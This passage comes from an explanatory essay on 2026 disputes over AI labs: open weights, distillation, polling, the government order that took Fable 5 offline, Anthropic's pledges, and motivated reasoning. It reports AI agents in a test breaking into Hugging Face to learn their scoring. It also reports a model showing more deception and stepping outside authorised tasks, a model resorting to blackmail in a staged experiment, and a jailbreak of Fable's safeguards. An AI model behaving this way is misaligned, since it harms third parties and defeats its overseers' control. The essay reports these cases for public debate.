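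A legal remedy will be hard to find. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, but a company's terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them. The firm also points out that AI companies facing lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books are in an awkward position to complain when others copy their outputs. Anthropic has tried technical measures. According to Zhou, in October it stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a trick that could help them extract the model's reasoning.

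Distillation and open weights are separate issues. A lab could distil a rival's model and keep the result closed, and most open-weight models would still exist if distillation stopped. But publishing a distilled model's weights does more commercial harm to the rival, because every other competitor then gets the copied skills for free.

### Whose interests do the positions serve?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. It is a better predictor for some companies than for others.

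| Company | Position | Commercial interest | Does interest predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed on the first day and founded the alliance for open models | Sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model | Yes |
| Microsoft | Organised the letter | Sells cloud computing for many models, but also owns a large stake in OpenAI | Mostly |
| Meta | Signed on the first day | Earns most of its money from advertising, so free models cost it little | Yes |
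| Hugging Face | Signed | Hosts open models | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Signed | Invests in start-ups that need cheap models | Mostly |
| Moonshot AI | Publishes its weights | Lacks chips and wants wide adoption | Yes |
| Google | Signed after the first day | Sells closed models, but also cloud computing | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Signed after the first day | Sells access to closed models | No |
| Anthropic | Did not sign, opposes a ban, wants testing and limits on chips and distillation | Sells access to closed models, and may have been copied | Partly |

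Commercial interest explains the first signers well, but not the split among the companies that sell closed models. OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't, though both had much the same reason to dislike free competition and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Signing committed OpenAI to little, since the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish their best model, and refusing when others had signed might have been embarrassing. One can also argue that openness serves OpenAI's interest, since Axios notes that restrictions could raise the cost of AI, slow its adoption and reduce the top labs' profits too. If commercial interest can explain both signing and refusing, it is little help in predicting which a company will do.

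Anthropic's critics are right that it has a lot to gain. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models even though he acknowledges that it would protect American AI companies from competition, which is hard to explain by profit alone. By contrast, action on distillation would benefit Anthropic directly, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese rivals. Compulsory testing would burden small teams more than Anthropic, though Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya thinks this is the right structure but doesn't want AI labs to set the thresholds alone.

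Amodei says he has held these views for years. That shows he didn't invent them in response to K3. But Anthropic has also sold closed models for years, and a commercial interest can shape sincere beliefs. The argument over SB 1047 is a better test. The bill would have imposed similar duties on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, yet only Anthropic came to favor it. Anthropic differed from its closest competitors well before Moonshot threatened any of them.

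The Next Web accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company complained that the order against Fable 5 was disproportionate because other models had the same capability, and supporters of open weights make a similar argument against a ban. The comparison is only partly fair, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still monitor and withdraw, which The Next Web admits is different from releasing its weights.

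### Why openness splits both camps

Many accelerationists want AI to spread as widely as possible. Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter, and Guillaume Verdon sees wide distribution as the best protection against tyranny. But Dean Ball, who opposed compulsory federal testing before joining OpenAI, reacted to K3 by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". He presumably worries that no company could recover the cost of training a frontier model if everyone could use it for free. OpenAI signed the letter about a week later.

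The Trump administration was similarly divided. Sacks championed open weights, while Kratsios and Bessent targeted the lab that had just published the strongest ones. Someone who wants fast progress for its own sake should welcome K3, but someone who wants it so that America stays ahead of China has reason to be alarmed.

Safety advocates disagree just as much. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, signed the letter, as did the research group EleutherAI, which has long published models for others to study. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, since otherwise the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones, whose safeguards users can often easily remove. But users could remove an American model's safeguards too, unless researchers invent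 safeguards that survive attempts to remove them. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training" as one promising approach.

Published weights are a more basic problem for campaigners who want to halt frontier development. Governments can inspect a few large data centres but can't easily stop thousands of people from improving a model they already have.

Much of the disagreement within the safety camp is over which danger people fear more. The risk that one of many users will make a weapon is a reason to give fewer people the most capable models, while the risk that a few companies or a government will use AI to dominate everyone else is a reason to give more people access. Someone who fears both might want open weights for most models and restrictions on the few that fail a test, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

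### What do voters think?

Pollsters have hardly asked the public about open weights. There seems to be no representative poll on the subject from 2025 or 2026, even though the dispute was in the news for much of the summer.

The clearest American result comes from September 2023, when YouGov asked 1,118 voters about making powerful AI models open source. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% were opposed and 23% in favour, leaving 30% who took neither side. The institute said it simplified the question because most people wouldn't know what model weights are. Many respondents had probably never thought about the issue, and the word "powerful" may have suggested danger.

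Other poll questions come close to asking about releasing weights, but they mention people who might misuse AI. In AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 65% said that keeping AI away from bad actors mattered more than providing its benefits to everyone. In June 2024 the institute asked voters to choose between moving as fast as possible and a careful approach that prevented the release of tools useful to terrorists and foreign adversaries. According to TIME, three quarters of voters in both parties chose the careful approach. Asking whether a hospital should be able to run a model on its own computers, so that patients' records never leave the building, would presumably get a very different answer.

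An online poll by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN shows how far wording can push results the other way. *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026) reports that 4,717 people responded within 24 hours in July 2026, and about 90% agreed that the supposed threat from Chinese models was really about America's wish to control AI. The respondents were visitors to CGTN's foreign-language platforms who chose to take part, so the figure is almost useless as a measure of public opinion in any country.

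Americans have clearer views on the chip controls that Amodei wants. In a May 2026 survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 58% favoured a complete ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China. A month later, the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reported that 66% supported closer congressional oversight of such exports and 13% opposed it. But a voter can want to keep chips from China and still be happy to download a Chinese model, so these polls don't measure views on open weights.

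## How do people react to what the leading labs do?

Few Americans trust the companies that build AI. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Polls often favor their sponsors, but that seems unlikely to explain this result because an AI company had little apparent reason to want it.

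Gentler questions get somewhat higher figures. In 2026 Gallup found 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. "Businesses" could include a supermarket that uses AI to order stock, so people weren't judging only the labs. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of US adults told Pew in November 2026 that they had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests. Every other group Pew asked about scored higher.

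Young adults are just as wary of individual executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an August poll for CNBC in which over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 said whether they trusted each of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. 69% didn't trust OpenAI's Sam Altman, and 71% didn't trust Mark Zuckerberg. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. The poll measured trust rather than hatred, though, and respondents who had never heard of Nadella may have picked "don't trust".

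Trust seems to have slipped in 2026, mostly among the young. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses rose gradually for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, which is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Among under-30s it fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remain the most trusting political group, but trust among them fell from 41% to 35%.

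Americans also rate some labs higher than others. In May, Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll published a reputation ranking of 100 well-known brands, in which Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans and Democrats rated OpenAI almost equally in 2024, but by 2026 its score was 12 points higher among Republicans. Anthropic's scores in the two parties were only a point apart, although it had been fighting the Trump administration since February. Anthropic's high rank may reflect the views of a fairly well-informed minority, since only 47% of registered voters in a Caltech sample had heard of it, compared with 74% for OpenAI.

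### The order that switched off Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of customers Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer filters. Experts at Amazon and five other companies then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon's chief executive alerted the Trump administration.

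On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. According to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the safeguards on a call and argued that the jailbreak was too specific to be very dangerous. At 5:21 that afternoon, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company then switched the models off for everyone.

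The two sides still disagree about what happened that day, and the people cited here were all anonymous and had an interest in defending their side. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken the request seriously. Another person on the government side said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. Someone close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said officials gave no details and demanded the model's removal within 90 minutes.

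Anthropic argued that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, removing Fable protected nobody from that particular attack. But Fox Business describes the jailbreak as opening up Mythos's full hacking abilities, which would make it much more serious.

According to several people who spoke to Fox Business, the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of Trump's new order on voluntary reviews. After Fable, a lab could reasonably doubt how voluntary the reviews were.

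Many outsiders suspected that the export order was revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and in March a federal judge called the reasoning behind the label "Orwellian". The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told Understanding AI that the export order had a firmer legal basis, and that export controls can amount to a licensing system.

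Kahn (2026) collected the first reactions in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order made little sense for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, because it might send Chinese-born researchers home. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic, writing that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at ...". Dean Ball speculated that some people who fear extinction, perhaps including Anthropic's staff, might welcome anything that slowed AI down.

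Access returned after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give the government its future frontier models before release and agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The government thus got much of what a testing law would have given it.

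### Did opponents of control object?

Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration and opposed mandatory federal testing, called the order "simply cartoonish". He pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from the British.

The best-known investors seem to have said less. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained on a podcast why they were backing Trump, and complained about President Biden's AI policies. In a Techdirt post collected in Masnick and Bode's *Marc andreessen stories*, Mike Masnick claims that both men stayed silent while Trump did what they had accused Biden of planning, and concludes that they had wanted access and power all along.

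Masnick is a hostile critic, and public silence is weak evidence, because investors who dine with the president can complain in private. The two men had also said on the podcast that governments should regulate AI once something happened that needed it, and they may have thought a working jailbreak qualified. But a month later, when the administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, their firm signed Microsoft's letter, so it was willing to oppose the administration publicly over some restrictions. A principled opponent of state control had at least as much reason to object in June, when the government shut down a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

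### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

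That motive is less sinister than a plan to escape, but it isn't very reassuring. It suggests that agents can attack an outside company for something as ordinary as a test score, and that a lab can't rely on a test's design alone to keep agents apart.

OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". Safety advocates saw it as evidence that loss of control had already begun on a small scale, and it moved Zvi Mowshowitz towards favouring a halt at OpenAI. Supporters of open weights stressed that closed models had carried out the attack.

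AI ethics critics can explain the incident without believing in superintelligence. A company ran a risky test with poor containment and another company suffered for it, which looks like ordinary negligence. But loss of control has been harder to dismiss as purely hypothetical since July.

Officials responded with the AI Kill Switch bill and, in November, a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This approach probably has public support. When Anthropic asked Americans to choose the three measures that would best make AI serve humanity, the most popular was holding companies legally liable for harm, which 47% chose. Only 27% chose slowing development for safety.

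### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Earlier that month, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) had noted concerns that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor for misbehaviour.

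An opponent of regulation can cite OpenAI's decision to hold back a bad model as proof that a lab will do so without a law. The decision presumably cost OpenAI revenue while it was competing with Anthropic for customers and investors. It also undermines the excuse that no lab can delay anything while its rivals race ahead.

Safety advocates can fairly reply that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and could lower the standard next time. Because the tests were internal, officials can't tell from the episode whether federal reviewers would have caught the same faults. Critics who care more about bias or fraud could add that alignment tests may not cover those harms.

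OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The delay to its flagship line was therefore only weeks long, much shorter than the pause campaigners want.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of trying to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that people could lose control of such systems or use them to amass power. They also say it has used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

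The signers come from camps that normally attack one another.

| Camp or interest | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute |
| Protest groups | Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable |
| Accelerationism | Guillaume Verdon |
| Open-source AI | Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital |
| AI ethics | Rumman Chowdhury, Émile Torres |
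| Authors' rights | Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild |
| Academia | Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl |

The signers of the MisAnthropic Statement "disagree on almost everything", according to Dan Hendrycks, the center's director (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). The wording helps them agree because they can read it differently. Verdon can take "self-serving regulation" to mean rules that keep out competitors, while the center has the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also helps that the signers don't ask for any particular law or action, since Elmore wants Anthropic to stop training frontier models and Verdon presumably wants more companies to catch up with it.

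The statement targets Anthropic, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only four months earlier. Its introduction accepts that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but says that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also describes a gap between the company's branding and its conduct. This is mainly a charge of hypocrisy. A company can be more hypocritical than its rivals without being more dangerous, so the statement does little to show which lab is safest.

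Anthropic had already answered some of the charges. It defended its weaker pledge on pausing by arguing that a lab that holds back alone gives an advantage to less responsible ones. It has also proposed mandatory independent safety tests for frontier models and giving the government power to block or recall dangerous ones, which would restrict Anthropic too. Amodei had also called for the whole industry to slow down in September. None of this really answers the center's complaint that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage.

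Investors weren't deterred. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By 24 November the statement had over 1,000 signatures.

### Which promises has Anthropic kept?

Anthropic's critics most often cite its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. According to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Anthropic originally promised to stop building its models if it came to believe that their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them (*Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, AI Now Institute). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

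Anthropic's reason is coherent, and much the same as the one that led lab employees to ask for a joint slowdown. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and could have foreseen that pausing alone would set it back. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, so dropping the promise for that reason took away most of its value.

The argument about Anthropic's character is older than this change. In November 2025 a long critique on the web forum LessWrong collected cases in which the company had, in its author's view, misled people or gone back on its word:

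- Amodei had said in 2022 that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead of other labs. At least two early investors understood that it wouldn't push the frontier, but by its own account it did so with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.
- Departing employees had signed agreements not to criticise the company, which also stopped them from revealing that they had signed. Anthropic addressed this in July 2024, about two months after OpenAI's similar agreements became public.
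- The company had lobbied to weaken frontier AI bills in California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight.

The most detailed objection came from a reader who owned shares in OpenAI and so had no financial reason to defend Anthropic. He accepted that Anthropic had done some shady things but thought "untrustworthy" was too vague, because the author didn't say whether the comparison was with other labs, ordinary companies or some ideal. He also argued that leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and that the critique mixed documented facts with guesses. For example, it treated Anthropic as no less commercial than OpenAI without comparing how many staff or how much computing each devotes to safety research.

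The author replied that a simple verdict can be accurate and asked for specific errors. Another reader thought motives were irrelevant, since Anthropic had made explicit statements and then broken them. Some Anthropic employees disputed that, remembering staying behind the frontier as a rough priority at the time, not a policy. One employee wrote elsewhere on the forum that many of the factual claims against the company were wrong, and that he would resign if it crossed any of the lines he had written down for himself.

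The objection about standards is fair. A more useful test is whether Anthropic keeps a commitment when doing so hurts the company, and its record on that is mixed. It kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons despite losing federal business and facing a long fight with the government, but it gave up its promise to pause. One difference is that refusing the Pentagon didn't make its models weaker than its rivals', whereas a pause would have. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest Anthropic's promises about how customers may use its models are more reliable than its promises about how fast it will build them.

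Anthropic's governance could make up for this if someone outside management could enforce a promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders therefore have little power to push Anthropic to take more risks or to restrain the founders. The trust remains as an outside check, but its powers can be amended.

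Outside watchdogs may depend on money from Anthropic's co-founders and employees too. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees also plan to donate. Much of this money will probably go to AI safety groups, including some that evaluate the labs. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worries that these groups would find it harder to recommend binding limits on Anthropic, even if every donor were sincere. The writer suggests checking in five years whether groups that recommended such limits have grown more slowly than the rest. Money from governments and older foundations could reduce the problem.

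### Do the labs exaggerate the danger?

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Girnus's complaint is more commercial, that the company turned danger into a brand. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very good, and Anthropic described Mythos in roughly those terms before it sold Fable, a filtered version, to the public.

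The best evidence for the charge comes from inside Anthropic, where a model resorted to blackmail in a staged experiment. A member of the alignment team said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model did produce the behaviour, so choosing a vivid scenario didn't amount to faking the result. But a scenario that researchers built to be memorable doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

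Some of Amodei's warnings are also hard to judge right or wrong. Future of Life Institute (2025) records that he told Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two to three years, but "could enable" leaves unclear how much help would count. His forecast that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027 is bolder, but because of "as early as", a later arrival wouldn't prove it wrong.

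There are three main reasons to doubt that the warnings are a sales technique. First, people with nothing to sell also give them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists academics such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio among the signers of its 2023 statement. Second, some insiders have given up their jobs over the danger, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Third, Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and become safe, then warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team at the time, so he isn't a complete outsider.

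If Girnus is right that Anthropic's language gave officials their justification for the June order, the warnings also hurt the company's business, because its marketing led to the loss of its best product for 18 days. Amodei considers the public's negative view of AI a big problem. In an August comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause and blamed a distrust of companies and governments that goes back decades. He thought the most accurate criticism of the labs was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. The polls partly fit his explanation. Distrust of tech leaders extends well beyond AI, but it can't by itself explain why trust among under-30s fell by a third in one year.

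The labs have asked for testing and licensing rules that would burden smaller competitors more, but in June Anthropic got an order aimed only at its own models. This doesn't clear Anthropic of hoping to gain from fear, since a company can hope for that and miscalculate, but it does count against the idea that the strategy is sophisticated.

### Or do they play it down?

Other critics think the labs say too little about the risks. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if making AI safe might be extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. The LessWrong critique treats this as a retreat from the 2023 position, and Amodei's remark does seem to shift the burden of proof to those who doubt AI can be controlled. Soares made a similar complaint about the soft wording of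 the lab employees' letter in 2026.

The June dispute is a more concrete example. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos's hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release, then described a jailbreak that unlocked some of those abilities as narrow and minor. Both statements could be true, but Anthropic was judging how serious a flaw in its own product was, days after launch and with a share sale approaching, so officials had good reason to want a second opinion.

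Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the labs play down the harm done by today's chatbots. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic has always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected this harm. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf said that Anthropic's February policy change dropped the company's "veneer of safety".

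Her criticism suggests how both charges could be true. A lab might exaggerate what its future models could do, which impresses investors and legislators, while minimising the faults of the model it is selling now. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also distinguished between current and future models. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he considers today's models low risk but fears future ones that repeatedly improve themselves, and doesn't think Anthropic is clearly on track to make those safe. An honest researcher who expected the danger to grow with capability would say this, and a marketing department would be unlikely to publish it about its own company.

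## How much of this judgement is motivated reasoning?

People who argue about the labs often explain their opponents' views by pointing to motives. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of deliberately spreading fear so that it can shape the rules. When some readers questioned the LessWrong critique of Anthropic, a commenter attributed their doubts to cognitive dissonance, in this case the discomfort of having trusted a company that then let them down. Those readers presumably believed what they wrote, so the commenter's charge is closer to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants instead of the most accurate one. Sincere people do this without noticing, so it is hard to prove even when it is easy to suspect.

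### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two goals that people can have when they reason. An accuracy goal is to reach the right answer, whatever it is, and a directional goal is to reach a particular answer. Either goal affects which memories, beliefs and rules of thumb a person uses. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, and may invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She keeps an "illusion of objectivity" because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted the opposite conclusion.

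Kunda also thought motivated reasoning was limited because people need a justification that might persuade a neutral outsider, and accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't find one. Disputes about AI labs leave a lot of room for such justifications, because much of the evidence consists of internal tests, claims by anonymous officials and forecasts about models that don't exist yet. An employee who wants to think well of Anthropic can correctly recall that it lost federal business over its limits on surveillance, and a critic can correctly recall that it dropped its promise to pause.

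Wanting to be accurate often improves people's judgement. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes if they knew, before they saw the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards made no difference. In one experiment, careful thought made judgements worse because it led people to give more weight to irrelevant details.

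Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested the theory on real political arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. In one task, students picked eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from. In another, they rated the strength of four arguments on each side. The researchers repeatedly told the students to be fair and said they would have to explain the issue to other students.

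Students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, and those who listed their thoughts mostly found fault with these opposing arguments. The most knowledgeable third chose sources on their own side 70–75% of the time. For example, knowledgeable opponents of gun control read roughly six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. The most knowledgeable students' views also became 27% more extreme on average after they rated a balanced set of arguments on affirmative action. The least knowledgeable students showed much weaker effects, or none.

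These were small samples from one university. Still, the result about knowledge is uncomfortable for anyone who follows AI closely, because people who know more can think of more objections to whatever they dislike. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, similarly argues in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to this. He adds that this should make people humble, unless motivated reasoning leads them to notice the bias only in those who disagree with them.

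In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan thinks the motive comes from people's concern for the groups they have ties to, whose members tend to share politically significant values. He doubts that many people define themselves by an ideology, and sees party or ideology as just a convenient way to measure these ties. The theory suits the AI dispute quite well, because one person's opinion of OpenAI has almost no effect on what OpenAI does but can affect how that person gets on with friends and colleagues. An engineer whose friends all work at start-ups and one whose friends all work on AI safety would each find it awkward to change sides, even if neither owned any shares.

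### Can fair-minded people stay this far apart?

The main objection to the theory is older than Kunda's article, and she took it seriously. In the 1970s, psychologists pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed likelier given what they already believed. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) revived this objection for a popular example of motivated reasoning, the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about whether humans are changing the climate. Many researchers assumed that Republicans were rejecting facts they disliked. Druckman and McGrath argue that the evidence fits equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

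The same could easily be true of AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that surveys Americans daily, asked people whether most others can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful". The trusting group supported AI development more, with an average score of 1.11 against 0.89. Someone who is wary of people in general will probably also be wary of a lab's safety report, even if they have no wish to think badly of the lab.

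Taber and Lodge accept part of the objection. They write that someone who has thought hard about an issue may be right to trust their existing view over a new claim from a political opponent, and that "skepticism" could then replace "bias" throughout their article. But they think this stops being reasonable at some point, because a person who distorts every new fact until it supports the old view can't learn anything.

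A worked example shows how far apart two unbiased people can remain. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a lab publishes an alarming test result about its own model, with enough detail for outsiders to check some of it. A candid lab would publish such a result with probability 0.8. A lab that exaggerates would do so with probability 0.6, because it sometimes prefers vaguer warnings that nobody can check. One reader, the believer, starts out 70% sure that the lab is candid. Another, the doubter, starts at 20%. By Bayes' rule, the believer's new probability is

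(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.76

and the doubter's is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.25

Both have changed their views in the same direction and by the correct amount, but they disagree as much as before. The report does little to settle their disagreement because either kind of lab would probably have published it.

Suppose instead that the lab withholds a product it could have sold. A candid lab does this with probability 0.3, and a lab that exaggerates does it with probability 0.05, since the exaggerating lab would lose money over a danger it doesn't believe in.

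| | Believer | Doubter | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| After the alarming report | 76% | 25% | 51 |
| After the costly act instead | 93% | 60% | 33 |

The costly act is more convincing because it is six times as likely from a candid lab as from one that isn't, while the report is only a third more likely. About six independent reports of this kind would move the doubter as far as one costly act.

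The doubter can still object that withholding the model didn't cost the company much, since calling a model too dangerous to sell may help advertise the next one. If a lab that exaggerates would withhold a product with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, the doubter's estimate rises only to 27%. So people who disagree about the meaning of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may be disagreeing about how much the delay cost the company. They could narrow that gap with better information about lost sales, but not by accusing each other of bias.

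Two unbiased people can even move further apart after reading the same report. If the doubter thinks a lab that exaggerates is more likely than a candid one to publish an alarming result, and so swaps the first two probabilities, the report lowers the doubter's trust from 20% to 16% while it raises the believer's to 76%. In an experiment this would look like motivated reasoning, even though neither person wanted a particular answer and they only made different assumptions about how labs behave.

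A biased person would instead treat opposite behaviour by the lab as support for the same view. If an alarming report makes the believer trust the lab more, silence when a report was due has to make the believer trust it less. With the original numbers, silence would lower the believer's trust from 70% to 54% and the doubter's from 20% to 11%. Someone who takes every warning as hype and every reassurance as a cover-up has a theory that nothing the lab does could count against, and so does an admirer who calls every warning honest and every silence prudent. A lab can exaggerate future dangers and play down current ones, but a critic who believes this should be able to describe a statement that would count in the lab's favour.

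### Why a change of label isn't enough

Researchers have mostly tried to detect political motives in two ways. They describe the same study to everyone but vary which party its conclusion suits, or they give everyone the same information about a policy but vary who endorses it. If people judge the study or policy differently depending on which version they see, the researchers conclude that a political motive affected their reasoning.

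*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that both methods often fail because the switch changes more than the motive. Suppose researchers tell some voters that Republicans support an AI bill and tell others that Democrats do. A Democrat who has read only a summary may reasonably take Republican support as evidence that the full text contains something he would dislike. The problem is worse when researchers switch a lab's name, since two labs can have very different records.

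In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) tested for motivated reasoning by giving people the same information in different orders. An unbiased person who learns two facts should reach the same conclusion whichever comes first. But a motive can distort how someone reads an argument only if they have that motive when they read it.

In the first experiment, Americans judged real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. The researchers randomly varied which party's endorsements people saw, and whether they saw them before or after reading reasons for or against the proposal. Endorsements from people's own party had more than twice as much influence on how they would vote as a favourable reason did. But the endorsements had no more influence when people saw them before the reasons, and people were no better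 at remembering reasons that suited their party. They seem to have treated the endorsement as useful information, without interpreting everything else to fit it.

The second experiment left out political parties and had people write an argument for or against a proposal, with the side chosen at random. Among people who learned their side only after reading the evidence, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those who argued against. When people knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Because the sides were random, neither party loyalty nor a preference for one side can explain these differences. About half of the increase seems to have arisen while people were reading, as those who were going to argue in favour gradually warmed to the proposal.

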